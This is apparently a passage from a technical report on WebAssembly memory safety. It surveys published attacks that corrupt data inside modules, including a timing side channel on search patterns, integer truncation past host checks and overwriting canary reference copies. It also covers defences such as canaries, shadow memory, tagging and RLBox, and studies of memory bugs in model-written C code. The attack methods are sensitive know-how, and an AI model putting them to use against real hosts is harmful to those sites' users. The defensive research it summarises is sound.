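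The third application searched secrets that users had stored. A JavaScript web server checked that the user was logged in, cleaned the search pattern, and passed it to a C module that did the search. The module kept the secrets in an array next to the pattern, so overflowing the array could overwrite the pattern after the server had cleaned it.

The attacker in this scenario runs a different website, which the victim visits while logged in to the search service. The browser's *same-origin policy* prevents one site from reading another's pages, so the attacker can't see the search results. But the attacker's site can make the victim's browser send requests to the service and measure how long the replies take. Some search patterns are extremely slow on certain texts and fast on others. If the attacker sends a pattern that is slow only when the secret begins with a guessed string, a delay shows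 that the guess is right. Corrias and colleagues recovered secrets this way, one character at a time.

The login check worked correctly throughout. The victim was logged in and entitled to search, and the module sent the results to nobody else. The attack was limited in practice because a reliable one-second delay usually required a secret of more than 20 characters. The work these patterns cause grows very quickly with the length of the text, so searching a short secret finishes too soon for the difference to show.

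Limiting how long the module may run would shorten the delay, but an attacker could still distinguish a search that hits the limit from one that returns at once. A more effective defense would be for the server to reject requests triggered by another site, a standard web protection that doesn't depend on anything in the module's memory.

### Which attempts worked

Corrias and colleagues tried several kinds of bug against each target, with uneven results.

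| Data that the attacker tried to change | Bug | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a database query | stack buffer overflow | worked, with few preconditions |
| Text of a database query | use-after-free | unstable |
| Nonce | use-after-free | worked, but unstable |
| Search pattern | buffer overflow | worked reliably |
| Search pattern | use-after-free | worked, with occasional failures |
| Search pattern | format string | failed |

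Buffer overflows worked best. The researchers note that an attacker can often find a buffer's size by trial and error, without the source code, as long as the attempts don't crash the program. A use-after-free is harder to find from outside, and exploiting one depends on which block the allocator returns next, which varies with the program's other activity. Format-string bugs were the hardest to exploit because the attacker needs exact addresses and several conditions that differ between programs.

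The format-string attack on the search pattern failed because the search engine crashed whenever it tried to process the altered pattern. Corrias and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suspect that the writes also damaged data the engine needed. Massidda and colleagues had succeeded with the same kind of bug against a password. This may be partly because a search pattern must follow a set syntax and a database query must be valid SQL, whereas almost any bytes can serve as a password. A flag such as `isAdmin` is even easier to corrupt, since C programs usually treat any nonzero value as true. If this explanation is right, the data used in permission checks is among the easiest in a module for an attacker to corrupt usefully.

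Crashes give some protection, but a host can easily lose it by starting a fresh copy of the module, because the attacker can then try again against the same memory layout. Counting traps gives the host a warning that the module can't suppress, and the host can stop serving users who cause many of them.

None of these results shows how often real programs are open to such attacks. ManuMassi's *vuln_wasm*, the code repository for the password study, describes its programs as "specifically built to be vulnerable". The researchers placed valuable data where a bug could reach it, as in their layout of the secrets array and the search pattern. In a real module, the data nearest a bug might be harmless, such as a font size. Both sets of experiments used C, and the results depend on Emscripten's memory layout and allocator, so they don't carry over directly to modules from other compilers. Corrias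 and colleagues recommend Emscripten's optional checks for stack damage and out-of-range accesses where a program can tolerate the slowdown.

### A number that the host and the module read differently

One case Corrias and colleagues describe involved no memory corruption. The host rejected a forbidden number and accepted others, but the module still ended up using the forbidden one.

This happens because JavaScript and the module store numbers differently. JavaScript's ordinary numbers can represent whole numbers exactly up to about nine quadrillion, but a module usually receives a whole number as a 32-bit integer, which has only 4,294,967,296 possible values. When JavaScript passes a larger whole number, the conversion keeps only the remainder after division by 4,294,967,296 and raises no error.

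Suppose record 7 is private and the host refuses any request for it. A user asks for record 4,294,967,303. The host passes the request on because this number is not 7. The number is 4,294,967,296 plus 7, so the module receives 7 and returns the private record.

| | Number it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host's check | 4,294,967,303 | not record 7, so allow |
| Module | 7 | return record 7 |

This check ran on the host, but it failed because the host checked one number and the module acted on another. The host can fix this fault by rejecting any number outside the 32-bit range, or by converting the number before checking it. Corrias and colleagues advise developers to validate types and ranges on both sides of the boundary.

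The replaced search pattern went wrong in a similar way. The server cleaned the pattern that the user typed, but the module searched with a different one. In both cases the host checked the data before it entered the module, and the value changed afterwards, by conversion in one case and by an overflow in the other. Checking only incoming data therefore doesn't show what the module will use.

The host can check permissions again when the module acts. If the private records are in the host's storage, the module has to request record 7 through an import, and the host can check that number and refuse, whether the 7 came from an honest request, a conversion or a corrupted variable. If the host has already copied all the records into linear memory, the module can read record 7 without another request, so the host's only check is the one on the incoming request.

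## 4,469 overflowing C programs: what compilers leave out and what can be added

Most of the attacks described so far needed the program to keep running after the overflow, long enough to use the altered data. A native program often stops before then because of a check the compiler added. In *The Security Risk of Lacking Compiler Protection in WebAssembly*, Stiévenart, De Roover and Ghafari (2021) measured how often the same faulty C program stops as native code but keeps running as WebAssembly.

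The researchers took their programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small C programs that each contain a known mistake. The programs make the mistake when they run but contain no attack. They chose tests for buffer overflows on the stack and the heap, and kept the 4,469 that would compile to WebAssembly, a little under half of them. They compiled each program with Clang's default settings, once for x86 processors and once for WebAssembly, then ran both versions 100 times and recorded which ones crashed.

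| Kind of test | Neither version crashed | Both crashed | Only x86 crashed | Only WebAssembly crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow (2,785 programs) | 1,824 | 107 | 854 | 0 |
| Heap overflow (1,684 programs) | 1,342 | 108 | 234 | 0 |

In 1,088 of the programs, or 24%, the x86 version crashed while the WebAssembly version kept running. All 1,088 x86 programs stopped with the message "stack smashing detected", which a program prints when it detects that an overflow has changed a stack canary. The researchers recompiled the programs with a different compiler, GCC, and the x86 versions crashed again. They then read the compiled code of one program from each of 70 groups of similar tests and found canary checks in the x86 code but none in the WebAssembly. The 234 programs in the heap row also overflowed the stack, because they copied data from the heap into a stack buffer that was too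 small.

One test program copies 100 characters into a 50-character buffer. The WebAssembly version reserves 64 bytes for the buffer, so it writes 36 characters past the reserved space. The program then prints the text and finishes normally.

In 71% of the programs neither version crashed, partly because the compiler had removed the faulty code while optimising, so the 24% is not an estimate of how many real overflows go unnoticed. Optimisation also affected the two versions differently. At a higher setting, Clang removed the overflow from the x86 version of one program but left it in the WebAssembly version, so a developer who tested only the x86 version would have missed it.

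Stiévenart and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 17,802 programs and many more kinds of mistake, and 4,911 of them behaved differently. Missing protections were one cause. Another was that WASI programs use a different C library from ordinary Linux programs. The two libraries handle misuse of memory functions differently, such as when a program tries to free a block using a pointer to the middle of it.

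### A permission check that runs after the overflow

Suppose one function copies a visitor's name into a small stack buffer, and the function that called it keeps the visitor's role in its own stack memory. A name long enough to overflow the buffer overwrites the role. In a native program, the copying function's canary stops the program before the caller reaches its permission check. In a module without canaries, the caller resumes and uses the altered role in that check.

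A crash stops the request, though crudely, and gives the developer something to investigate. The module's log would instead show an administrator doing something administrators are allowed to do.

### Stack canaries and their two weaknesses

Programs that use WASI can now have canaries too. Clang adds them, and the WASI C library chooses their value when the program starts. In *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024), Michaud and colleagues examined this implementation and said they knew of no equivalent for modules in browsers or Node.js.

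Michaud and colleagues reran the Juliet tests with stack canaries switched on, and the programs detected 60% of the stack overflows. The programs also stopped in 20% of the heap tests, but all of those were mislabeled stack overflows. Stack canaries can't detect a true heap overflow because it writes away from the stack.

A canary also misses any overflow that ends before reaching it. If the same function stores the role between the buffer and the canary, a short overflow can change the role and leave the canary intact. The program checks the canary only when the function ends, so a permission check inside that function would already have used the altered role.

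The researchers also found that the canary check itself could fail. The program checks the canary against a reference copy, which the WASI library kept in linear memory among the static data. When the stack comes first in memory, the static data lies directly above it, so a long enough overflow can overwrite both the canary and the reference copy with the same value, and the check passes. When the static data comes first, an overflow on the stack writes upward, away from the reference copy. LLVM's linker now puts the stack first by default, which leaves the reference copy within reach of an overflow.

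Michaud and colleagues fixed this by moving the reference copy into a WebAssembly global variable, which an overflow can't reach. A developer could protect a role the same way if it is a single number. But compilers usually put a C program's global variables in linear memory, so the developer would have to deliberately place the role in a WebAssembly global. An attacker might still change the data the module uses to work out the role, or redirect a function call to bypass the check.

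The other weakness is that an attacker can sometimes predict the canary, which makes it useless. A module has no source of random numbers of its own, so the WASI library asks the runtime for some. If the runtime reports a failure, the library instead calculates the canary from a memory address that is the same in every run, so the canary doesn't change between runs.

To see when this could happen, the researchers tested six runtimes on Linux while blocking the usual sources of randomness. When they blocked the system call for random numbers, two runtimes, iwasm and wasm3, gave the program the same canary each time. When they also blocked the files that supply random data, Wasmtime, Wasmer and wasmi crashed, and only WasmEdge still produced changing values. All six worked normally without the restrictions, so the weakness matters mainly in places such as hardened containers, where a cautious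 host might well run untrusted code. Michaud and colleagues changed the library so that the program stops at startup if it can't get random numbers.

### Adding canaries to finished modules and fuzzing them

A compiler can add canaries only if the developer has the source code. *Fuzzm* (Lehmann, Torp and Pradel, 2021) describes a tool that adds them to a finished module. The tool rewrites every function to place a canary and check it on exit. It also puts canaries on both sides of each heap block, and the program checks these when it frees the block.

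On ten programs, stack canaries increased running time by an average of 6%, heap canaries by 5%, and both together by 11%. The largest slowdown with both was 35%, in a PDF tool that allocates memory very often. The rewritten programs gave the same output as the originals on 138 test inputs, and the canaries stopped all three attacks from the 2020 study.

Fuzzm writes the expected canary value into each function's instructions, where an overflow can't change it. But the value stays the same from run to run, and anyone with a copy of the module can read it.

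Heap canaries often detect an overflow too late to protect a permission, because the program checks them only when it frees the block. A program might keep a user's record on the heap until the user logs out, and check the role in it many times before then. If it never frees the block, it never checks the canaries.

The tool, Fuzzm, is mainly for *fuzzing*, running a program many times on automatically generated inputs to find bugs. It keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code, varies them further and records any crashes. An overflow that doesn't crash the program looks like a normal run, so the added canaries make more bugs visible. About 44% of the crashes Fuzzm found came from the canaries. Over 24 hours, it found an average of 40 distinct crashes in each of 28 programs, although several crashes can come from the same bug. For 18 of the programs, the researchers had only the compiled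 module.

Fuzzing the native version of a program isn't enough. In one example, the native and WebAssembly compilers placed two buffers in different orders, so an overflow that was harmless in the native program could change the module's behaviour.

Fuzzing doesn't protect a module while it runs, but fixing a bug it reveals protects everything in the module's memory that the bug could have reached. However, a fuzzer can't show that no bugs remain. Fuzzm found no crashes in flac and libtiff, two widely used media programs, even though the researchers had picked versions with known memory flaws.

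### Checking every memory access

A canary reveals an overflow only after memory has been overwritten, whereas a *sanitizer* checks each read and write as it happens. The best known is AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that makes the program keep a map, called *shadow memory*, of the bytes it may currently use. The program checks this map before each access and stops if the address is not allowed, so altered data never reaches a permission check.

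Developers mostly use sanitizers for testing, because the checks slow programs considerably. Draissi and colleagues describe AddressSanitizer, which needs the source code, as the standard way to identify memory corruption, with almost no false alarms. The sanitizer WBSan works on compiled WebAssembly modules without their source code, but the same researchers note that it misses more bugs.

Jiang and Hua's *WASHADOW* keeps the memory map in the runtime. The tool rewrites a compiled module so that it requests a check before each memory access, and a modified Wasm3 runtime performs the check. For every 16 bytes of linear memory, the runtime keeps one byte of shadow memory that records whether they hold constants, a canary, data in use or nothing. Because the map marks constants as read-only, the check should stop an overflow from changing a fixed file name, as happened in the 2020 attack on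 Wasmtime.

WASHADOW detected 13 of 15 bugs in small test programs, while Fuzzm's canaries detected five. The test set somewhat favoured WASHADOW because Jiang and Hua included kinds of bug they had designed it to detect. WASHADOW also detected 76 of 85 published flaws in four real projects, including libpng and libcurl. The overflows it missed ended in padding, the unused bytes a compiler sometimes leaves after a buffer. Jiang and Hua regard these overflows as harmless.

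The protected modules were 26.5% larger and took 108.5% longer to run on average. Each test lasted about a twentieth of a second, and Wasm3 interprets instructions instead of compiling them, so the slowdown could be quite different on a runtime such as Wasmtime.

This kind of shadow memory records whether memory is in use, but not which pointers may use it. It would therefore miss the use-after-free attack on the password check in the previous section, because the reused block would be marked as in use again and accesses through the old pointer would be allowed. AddressSanitizer reduces this risk by delaying the reuse of freed blocks.

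### Memory tagging in hardware

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, available on some recent processors, checks whether a pointer matches the memory it accesses. Every 16 bytes of memory carry one of 16 tags, and every pointer carries a tag in its unused upper bits. The processor compares the tags on each access and reports an error if they differ. The allocator tags each new block and changes the tag when the program frees the block. An overflow into a neighbouring block therefore usually causes a mismatch, as does an access through an old pointer, even after the block has been reused.

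*Cage* (Fink, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies tagging to WebAssembly. Its compiler tags the heap and stack data of C and C++ programs without changes to the source code, and a modified version of Wasmtime translates the tagging into Arm's instructions. The researchers report that this slows programs by less than 5.8% and increases memory use by less than 5.3%.

Those figures come from PolyBench/C, a set of small numerical programs. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured tagging on a wider range of native programs and found that the slowdown varied greatly between processors. In the strictest mode, which stops a program at the faulty access, a standard set of benchmarks took 56% longer on average on the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, and one program took 6.64 times as long. The same set took only 10% longer on a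 server processor from Ampere. On a newer set, the average slowdown on Apple's M5 was 2%. The researchers traced the worst slowdowns to design choices in the processors, which suggests that later chips can avoid them.

Some processors also offer a faster mode that records a mismatch but lets the program continue, usually until its next system call. This could be too late for a permission check, because a host and its module normally run in the same process. The module could read an altered role and call `delete_note`, and the host could change its records before the operating system stops the program.

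The two groups reached different conclusions about replacing the runtime's bounds checks with tags. Fink and colleagues measured a speedup of more than 5.1% for modules with 64-bit addresses, while Noh and colleagues found no clear gain over existing software sandboxing methods.

Tagging can also fail by chance. If the allocator picks tags at random, a wrong pointer has the right tag one time in 16, so the processor detects a given bad access about 94% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying, with new tags each time, has a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts, because the chance that all 11 fail is (15/16)^11, or about 0.49. But most of those attempts would crash the module.

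Where the role is stored determines whether any of these protections helps a permission check. In the table, an overflow starts in a name buffer and writes consecutive bytes until it reaches the role.

| Where the role is | Stack canary | Heap canary (Fuzzm) | Shadow memory (WASHADOW) | Tagging in strict mode (Cage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the calling function's stack data | stops the program when the copying function ends | no effect | stops the write | probably stops the write |
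| Beside the buffer, in the same function's stack data | misses it | no effect | misses it | probably stops the write |
| In the next heap block | no effect | stops the program when it frees the name's block | stops the write | probably stops the write |
| In the same heap record as the name | no effect | misses it | misses it | misses it |

The last row describes an ordinary way to write C. A programmer who defines a user record with a name and a role puts them side by side in one block, and every tool in the table treats that block as a single object. The notes module in the first section has a similar problem. Its name buffer and role have fixed addresses, so they are probably C global variables, and Cage tags only the heap and the stack.

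### Learning what a program normally does

WALMA and WADE, two systems from 2026, learn how a program normally behaves and report departures from it.

WALMA, by Draissi and colleagues, turns a copy of linear memory into a greyscale image 256 pixels wide, with one pixel per byte. Regular data, such as rows of pixels or frames of audio, forms stripes, which an overflow tends to disrupt. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on normal and corrupted runs of each program.

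The larger of their two networks classified 95% to 100% of the copies correctly for four of five programs with known flaws, and it raised no false alarms on any of them. For the fifth, a PDF tool whose memory looks irregular even in normal use, it missed 52% of the corrupted copies. Each program needs its own network, since one trained on four programs and tested on the fifth was sometimes no more accurate than guessing. A new version of a program also needs new training if it arranges its data differently.

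Checking memory before every import call made programs take 1.07 to 1.69 times as long, depending on how often they called the host. Checking at that point is useful because the host can still refuse the call. But WALMA would not detect Bartholomew's overflow because four bytes is too small.

The system in *WADE* tracks the order in which a program's functions call each other. A neural network learns the usual sequences from normal runs and raises an alert at an unlikely call. The researchers tested it on 67 vulnerable programs, 60 of which Claude Opus 4 wrote as variations on published examples. It detected every attack and wrongly flagged 0.42% of normal runs.

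WADE excludes attacks that change only data. In the notes module, a user with an altered role triggers the same function calls as a real administrator, so the sequence looks normal. The paper argues that such attacks are relatively rare against WebAssembly, but the published attacks on a password, a database query and a search pattern in the previous section all worked by changing data, as did the 2020 attacks on a web page and a file name.

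A false alarm rate of 0.42% is also a bigger problem than it looks when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, 1,000 runs produce about one correct alert and four false ones. A host that ended a session after every alert would mostly interrupt innocent users.

### Memory-safe languages and the C code they link to

A *memory-safe* language prevents most of these mistakes. In Rust, an array's length is always known, and the program checks any index that the compiler can't prove valid. If the notes module copied names with a Rust loop, the check would fail at the seventeenth character and the program would stop before overwriting the role. Rust's compiler also rejects ordinary code that uses memory after freeing it. Go and Java avoid the same bug with a garbage collector, which reclaims memory only when nothing in the program refers to it.

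The language checks access to each field separately, so a user's role is protected even when it sits beside a name in the same record. Only code that explicitly assigns a new role can change it. The programmer can still write the wrong permission rule, but an overflow in a text parser can no longer change who is an administrator.

A memory-safe language doesn't prevent memory bugs in code that bypasses its rules. Rust programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` and use unchecked pointers inside it, for example to call C functions or to avoid a slow check. A mistake there can overwrite anything in linear memory, including data that belongs to safe code. Developers can tell the compiler to reject unsafe blocks in their own package, but not in the libraries it uses.

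Linked C libraries are a common source of such mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues note in the Fuzzm paper that a WebAssembly module contains its own copies of its libraries, including the standard C library. A Rust program that uses a C image decoder therefore normally shares one linear memory with it, and an overflow in the decoder can change a role stored by the Rust code.

Vassena and Patrignani (2019), in *Memory Safety Preservation for WebAssembly*, warned that memory bugs inside the sandbox undermine the work put into languages such as Rust. They proposed compilers whose output would stay memory-safe whatever code a developer linked to it. In the short term, they thought, a compiler might do this by using the boundaries that WebAssembly already enforces between modules. For instance, the image decoder could run as a separate module with its own memory, receiving a file and returning pixels.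 An overflow in the decoder could then corrupt the picture but not reach the role.

As a longer-term option, they pointed to Memory Safe WebAssembly, a proposed extension that would require changes to the runtimes. In it, programs reach memory through *handles*, which are pointers that carry the limits of the area they may access. Languages that use the garbage-collected storage in WebAssembly 3.0, such as Kotlin, already get some separation from C code linked into the same module, because that code can write only to linear memory.

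Much existing software will still stay in C and C++. According to a survey that Michaud and colleagues cite, 64.2% of more than 8,000 modules collected in 2020 came from those two languages, and Fink and colleagues consider it infeasible to rewrite all such code. New plugins are easier, since someone who asks a model to write one can ask for Rust as easily as for C. A host that compiles the source itself can also refuse unsafe blocks in the plugin's own code, but a host that receives only a finished module can't tell whether its instructions came from safe code.

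## What 37,797 websites do with data that comes out of a module

The developers of a host can decide how far it should trust a module's output without knowing how the module was written. Many websites trust that output completely. Researchers from the University of Duisburg-Essen, TU Braunschweig and Amazon Web Services examined 37,797 domains to study how a memory bug inside a module can become an attack on a site's visitors. They presented the paper, *Wemby's Web*, at the software-testing conference ISSTA in June 2025.

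### From linear memory to a script in the page

A C module usually returns text by giving JavaScript the address where the text starts. JavaScript reads the bytes from linear memory and turns them into a string. The string doesn't record where it came from, so the rest of the page's code treats it like text that the site's developers wrote.

Some browser features are dangerous to use on untrusted text. The function `eval` runs text as JavaScript. Assigning text to an element's `innerHTML` property makes the browser read it as HTML, which can contain scripts. If an attacker uses an overflow to put a script in the text, the script runs in the visitor's browser with the same powers as the site's own code. This is *cross-site scripting* (XSS). The malicious picture in the 2020 study caused it through a similar function, `document.write`.

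As in the 2020 attacks, the sandbox stays intact and the harm happens outside it. Developers probably overlook the danger because the module and the JavaScript belong to the same site, and calling the module from JavaScript looks like calling any other library.

The script can also get past permission checks that run outside the module. Suppose the visitor is an administrator of the notes service. When the script sends a request to delete a note, the browser attaches the administrator's login. The server's permission check passes and the server deletes the note, because the check doesn't establish whether the administrator meant to delete it.

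Other hosts can make the same mistake with other functions. For instance, an agent framework might paste a file name from a module into a shell command. The server that put a corrupted nonce into a template made a similar mistake.

If a module returns plain text, the page can simply assign the string to `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`, and the browser then displays any markup as ordinary characters. This doesn't work for a module that produces HTML, such as one that formats users' comments. For such a module, the page has to remove dangerous markup from the output with code that runs outside the module.

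### What the 77.81% measures

Of the domains, 29,411 (77.81%) fully trusted data from sources that an attacker might control. Accounts of the study differ on whether this means data going into the module or data coming out. The abstract connects the figure with module memory, whose contents sites implicitly trust and frequently pass to `eval` or `innerHTML`. *WebAssembly Under the Microscope*, an announcement from the Duisburg-Essen software institute paluno, describes the 77% as domains that load data into their modules without adequately verifying its source. Kremer's *New Publication at ISSTA* (2025) also describes data that sites send to WebAssembly apps.

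An attack like the one above needs both. A site might decode strangers' pictures in a module but draw only the resulting pixels, so the module's output never reaches an unsafe function. Another site might pass a module's text to `innerHTML` when no outsider can influence the module. Draissi and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Wemby study, later summarised that study as finding "thousands of websites" that pass attacker-controllable module data to unsafe functions. "Thousands" would be an understatement for the headline figure of 29,411, so the number of sites that do both may be well below it.

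The study's keywords include *taint tracking*. A taint tracker marks data from a source that an outsider can influence, such as the address of a web page, which anyone who writes a link can choose. It keeps the mark on the data as the program copies and combines it, and reports when marked data reaches a sensitive function. According to *Riding out DOMsday* (2018), a study of cross-site scripting in the browser, such a report shows only that data from the source can reach the function. The page may have made the data harmless first, for example by rejecting everything except digits.

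Modules make data harder to track. Stuker, Munsters and colleagues warn in *JASMaint* that mixing JavaScript with code compiled to WebAssembly makes an application harder to understand and raises the risk of attacks. A tracker that handles only JavaScript loses the marks on data that enters linear memory, which holds only plain bytes. It must either follow the data through the module's instructions or treat everything that comes out as marked.

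Treating all of a module's output as marked fits memory bugs quite well, though it sounds too cautious. A module might return a fixed error message unrelated to the visitor's input. An exact tracker would leave the message unmarked because the programmer wrote no code combining the two, but an overflow from the visitor's input could overwrite it.

### How many sites an outsider could attack

Unchecked trust does no harm by itself. An attacker also needs a memory bug in the module, a way to trigger it from outside, and a path from the bug to data that the site later uses for something powerful. The 77.81% figure doesn't measure any of these. In the abstract, the researchers report several memory bugs on the websites they tested, including one on Zoom, but don't say how many sites an outsider could exploit. The evidence shows that unchecked trust is widespread and confirms a few bugs, so it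 would be wrong to describe 29,411 sites as vulnerable.

The researchers found the bugs with Wemby, a fuzzer for websites that use WebAssembly. Like Fuzzm, it adds checks for memory corruption to compiled modules. On average it ran 232 times as fast as existing WebAssembly fuzzers, but it reached only 46% more code than the best earlier tool, probably because most of the extra runs repeated paths it had already tried.

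According to paluno, an attacker could have exploited the Zoom flaw through manipulated video data. Video is a likely route because its formats are complicated and the data often comes from other people. The researchers informed the affected providers.

Modules on other sites may be quite different from Zoom's. HTTP Archive, a project that surveys how developers build websites, found in 2025 that the smaller half of modules ranged from 2 to 14 kilobytes. These were typically utilities such as checksum calculators, often written in Rust or AssemblyScript. A site that trusts a checksum from such a module is in much less danger than one that displays text from a large C program. Modules at the 90th percentile were 381 kilobytes on desktop pages, and the larger ones were usually full applications.

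Sites also share modules. If thousands of them use the same image decoder, finding one bug in it could suddenly change the proportion of sites known to be vulnerable. For the same reason, fuzzing a few well-known applications can't give a reliable estimate of that proportion.

Part of the same research group has since tried to prevent the corruption inside the module. *When Browser Memory Becomes a Bento Box* (Kremer, 2026) describes Bento, a tool by Draissi and Davi that rewrites a finished module to use several memories. Bento works out which instructions use the stack, the heap and the global data, and gives each area its own memory, which keeps an overflow on the stack away from HTML on the heap. The researchers report in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Webassembly Security* that Bento stopped attacks on libpng and the PDF tool PDFAlto, and slowed programs by 3%. Like Cage, Bento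 would probably not protect the role in the notes module, because the role sits in the global data with the name buffer.

Another of the group's tools, Waslr, gives a module a new memory layout each time it loads. The chance of guessing an address falls to as little as one in 6.4 million, and programs run 3% to 8% slower. In that best case, a malicious picture that needed one correct guess and reached 10,000 visitors would have about a 0.16% chance of working on at least one of them.

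### Untrusted types in Firefox

A host can also assume that corruption will happen and check whatever leaves the sandbox. Firefox does this in its *renderer*, the part of the browser that turns a site's files into a visible page. The renderer is mostly C++ and uses C and C++ libraries for jobs such as decoding fonts and images. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer (Extended Version)* (2020) presents RLBox, a framework for moving such libraries into sandboxes. Early versions used separate processes and Native Client, an older sandbox from Google. Since Firefox 95, released in December 2021, the browser has used RLBox with WebAssembly for several libraries, including a font engine and a spelling checker.

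RLBox gives every value from the sandbox a *tainted* type. C++ compilers track the type of each value, so the compiler distinguishes a tainted number from an ordinary one. It rejects renderer code that makes a decision based on a tainted number until the programmer adds a step that checks the number and converts it to an ordinary one.

Suppose an image decoder reports that it has finished row 70,000 of a picture with 600 rows. If the renderer used that number as an index into its own array of rows, it would write outside the array, and the decoder's bug would cause a memory error in the browser. With RLBox, the programmer has to handle the tainted number before the renderer can use it as an index, and comparing it with 600 is enough.

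Validation takes work, so RLBox requires it only where a value could do harm. Renderer code can add tainted numbers because the result is also tainted. It can write through a tainted pointer because RLBox has already checked that the pointer leads into the sandbox. Data that the renderer and the library share stays in the sandbox's memory, and the renderer reads it through tainted types. The renderer calls the library only through RLBox, and registers any callbacks with RLBox.

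The main advantage is that a programmer can't simply forget to validate a value. In the web applications that Wemby examined, a string from a module and a string from the developer have the same JavaScript type, so forgetting produces no error. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, could mark module data in a similar way. Sites can also turn on Trusted Types, a browser feature that acts where the data is used, blocking ordinary strings from reaching `innerHTML` until an approved function has processed them.

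A compiler can require a validation step but can't ensure that the step is adequate, since a programmer could write one that accepts every value. The host should also copy a value out of the sandbox and check the copy. If it checks the original and reads it again later, another thread in the module may have changed the value in between.

### What a check on a returned value can establish

A validation step can check a returned value against fixed rules and facts the host already knows. It can reject values that make no sense, but it will accept a wrong value that is consistent with those rules and facts.

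| Value from the module | What the host can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Row number in a picture | it is below 600 | whether the decoder meant this row |
| Pixels of a picture | their length matches the width and height | whether they match the original file |
| Text for a web page | its length and characters | whether it is the text the user wrote |
| A user's number | an account with that number exists | whether that user made the request |
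| "Access allowed", as 1 or 0 | it is 1 or 0 | whether access should be allowed |

The check on the row number is strong because it accepts only 600 of about 4.3 billion values, and any of the 600 is safe for the renderer's memory. The check on "access allowed" accepts two values, and an attacker only needs to change one into the other. RLBox would reject renderer code that branched directly on this answer, which would at least alert the programmer. But the programmer couldn't usefully validate the answer alone. To check whether 1 is correct, the host would have to look up the user's permissions itself, and then it wouldn't need the module's answer.

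This limit is acceptable in Firefox because the renderer doesn't rely on a font engine to decide who may delete a file. If an attacker corrupts the font engine, text may look wrong, which is a much smaller problem than a corrupted browser. RLBox also keeps content from different sites in separate sandboxes, so a malicious image from one site can't read or alter an image from another. Validation couldn't provide that separation, since a stolen image has the same format as a legitimate one.

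The host can check some of a module's answers without repeating the module's work. If a module unpacks a file, for example, the host can check whether the result is correct by calculating its cryptographic hash and comparing it with one that the file's publisher supplied.

Permissions can work this way if the host issues the evidence. When a user logs in, the host could create a short ticket with the user's number and role, and sign it with a key that never enters linear memory. The module would pass the ticket along with each request, and the host would verify the signature. An overflow that changed "member" to "administrator" would make the signature invalid. If the module held two users' tickets, an overflow could still replace one with the other, so the host would need to run a separate copy of the module for each user or tie each ticket to its session.

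## How often code written by AI models contains memory errors

The attacks described so far used a memory bug that a programmer had made or a researcher had planted. When a model writes a plugin, it may introduce such a bug itself. Published estimates of how often model-written programs contain memory bugs range from a few per cent to more than half, largely because researchers set very different tasks and count flaws differently.

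### Warnings and confirmed errors

Some older figures are high but hard to interpret. ESBMC, a tool that searches for an input that would make a program misbehave, found one for 51.2% of the programs in FormAI, an early collection of C programs written by GPT-3.5. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, ran the same tool on solutions to programming-contest problems. It reported a fault in 56.9% of the model-written programs it could decide and in 60.1% of the human-written ones. ESBMC considers every possible input, including ones that the problem rules out, so a high rate isn't evidence of a weakness specific to models.

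Static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the code, also produce many doubtful warnings. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (2026) reports defect rates of 27.9% to 48.5% for three small open models, measured with the analyser CodeQL. Some findings are dangerous, such as copying text without checking its length, and others are milder, such as not checking whether the program read its input successfully. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 120 pieces of agent-written code that another analyser, Semgrep, had flagged. About half were false alarms, and only 11.4% were definitely vulnerable.

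Running the code gives better evidence of memory errors. If AddressSanitizer stops a program, or if an input known to crash a faulty version also crashes the new one, the error is almost certainly real. But these tests miss errors that their inputs don't trigger.

### Short C++ programs

Mahmud and colleagues asked three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) to solve 851 contest problems in C++, three times each. They ran the programs on the problems' public tests with AddressSanitizer and a companion tool that detects other undefined behaviour. The tools reported an error in 9.3% of the model-written programs that compiled, and in 2.6% of human solutions to the same problems.

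| Error, per 100 programs that compiled | Model-written | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Signed integer overflow | 5.05 | 0.66 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 2.39 | 0.24 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Stack buffer overflow | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Use-after-free | 0.06 | 0.06 |

More than half of the 9.3% comes from integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its type. An overflow corrupts memory only if the program then uses the wrong number, for example as a size or a position.

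The table's heap class combines out-of-bounds reads and writes, so there is no separate rate for writes, the errors that can change a stored role. Use-after-free errors are almost absent, probably because contest programs finish quickly and rarely free memory by hand. They have more opportunities to occur in a plugin that keeps users' records between requests.

Most of the extra errors were in programs that also gave wrong answers. Only 19% of the model-written programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones. Among those, the tools flagged 1.8% of the model-written programs and 3.6% of the human ones. After allowing for test results and differences between problems, the researchers still found about twice the odds of an error in model-written code. They make no claim about frontier models, which are much more capable than the three they tested.

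### Flaws in real C and C++ projects

Several benchmarks test models at places in real projects where a programmer once made a mistake. Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2025) built *SecRepoBench* from 318 flaws that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found in 27 C and C++ projects. For each flaw, they removed the code around the eventual fix and asked a model to fill the gap from a description that didn't mention security. They then checked the completed code with the project's own tests and the input that had crashed the flawed version.

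The best result came from OpenAI's o3 model in OpenHands, a framework that lets a model explore a project and run commands. It produced working code in 76.4% of tasks and working code without the flaw in 53.5%, so about 30% of its working solutions failed the security test. The most common cause was a missing check. For example, the programmers' fix in the spelling checker hunspell compares a position with the length of the word, and o3 left that comparison out. The leaderboard on the SecRepoBench website lists the same top scores and no newer models.

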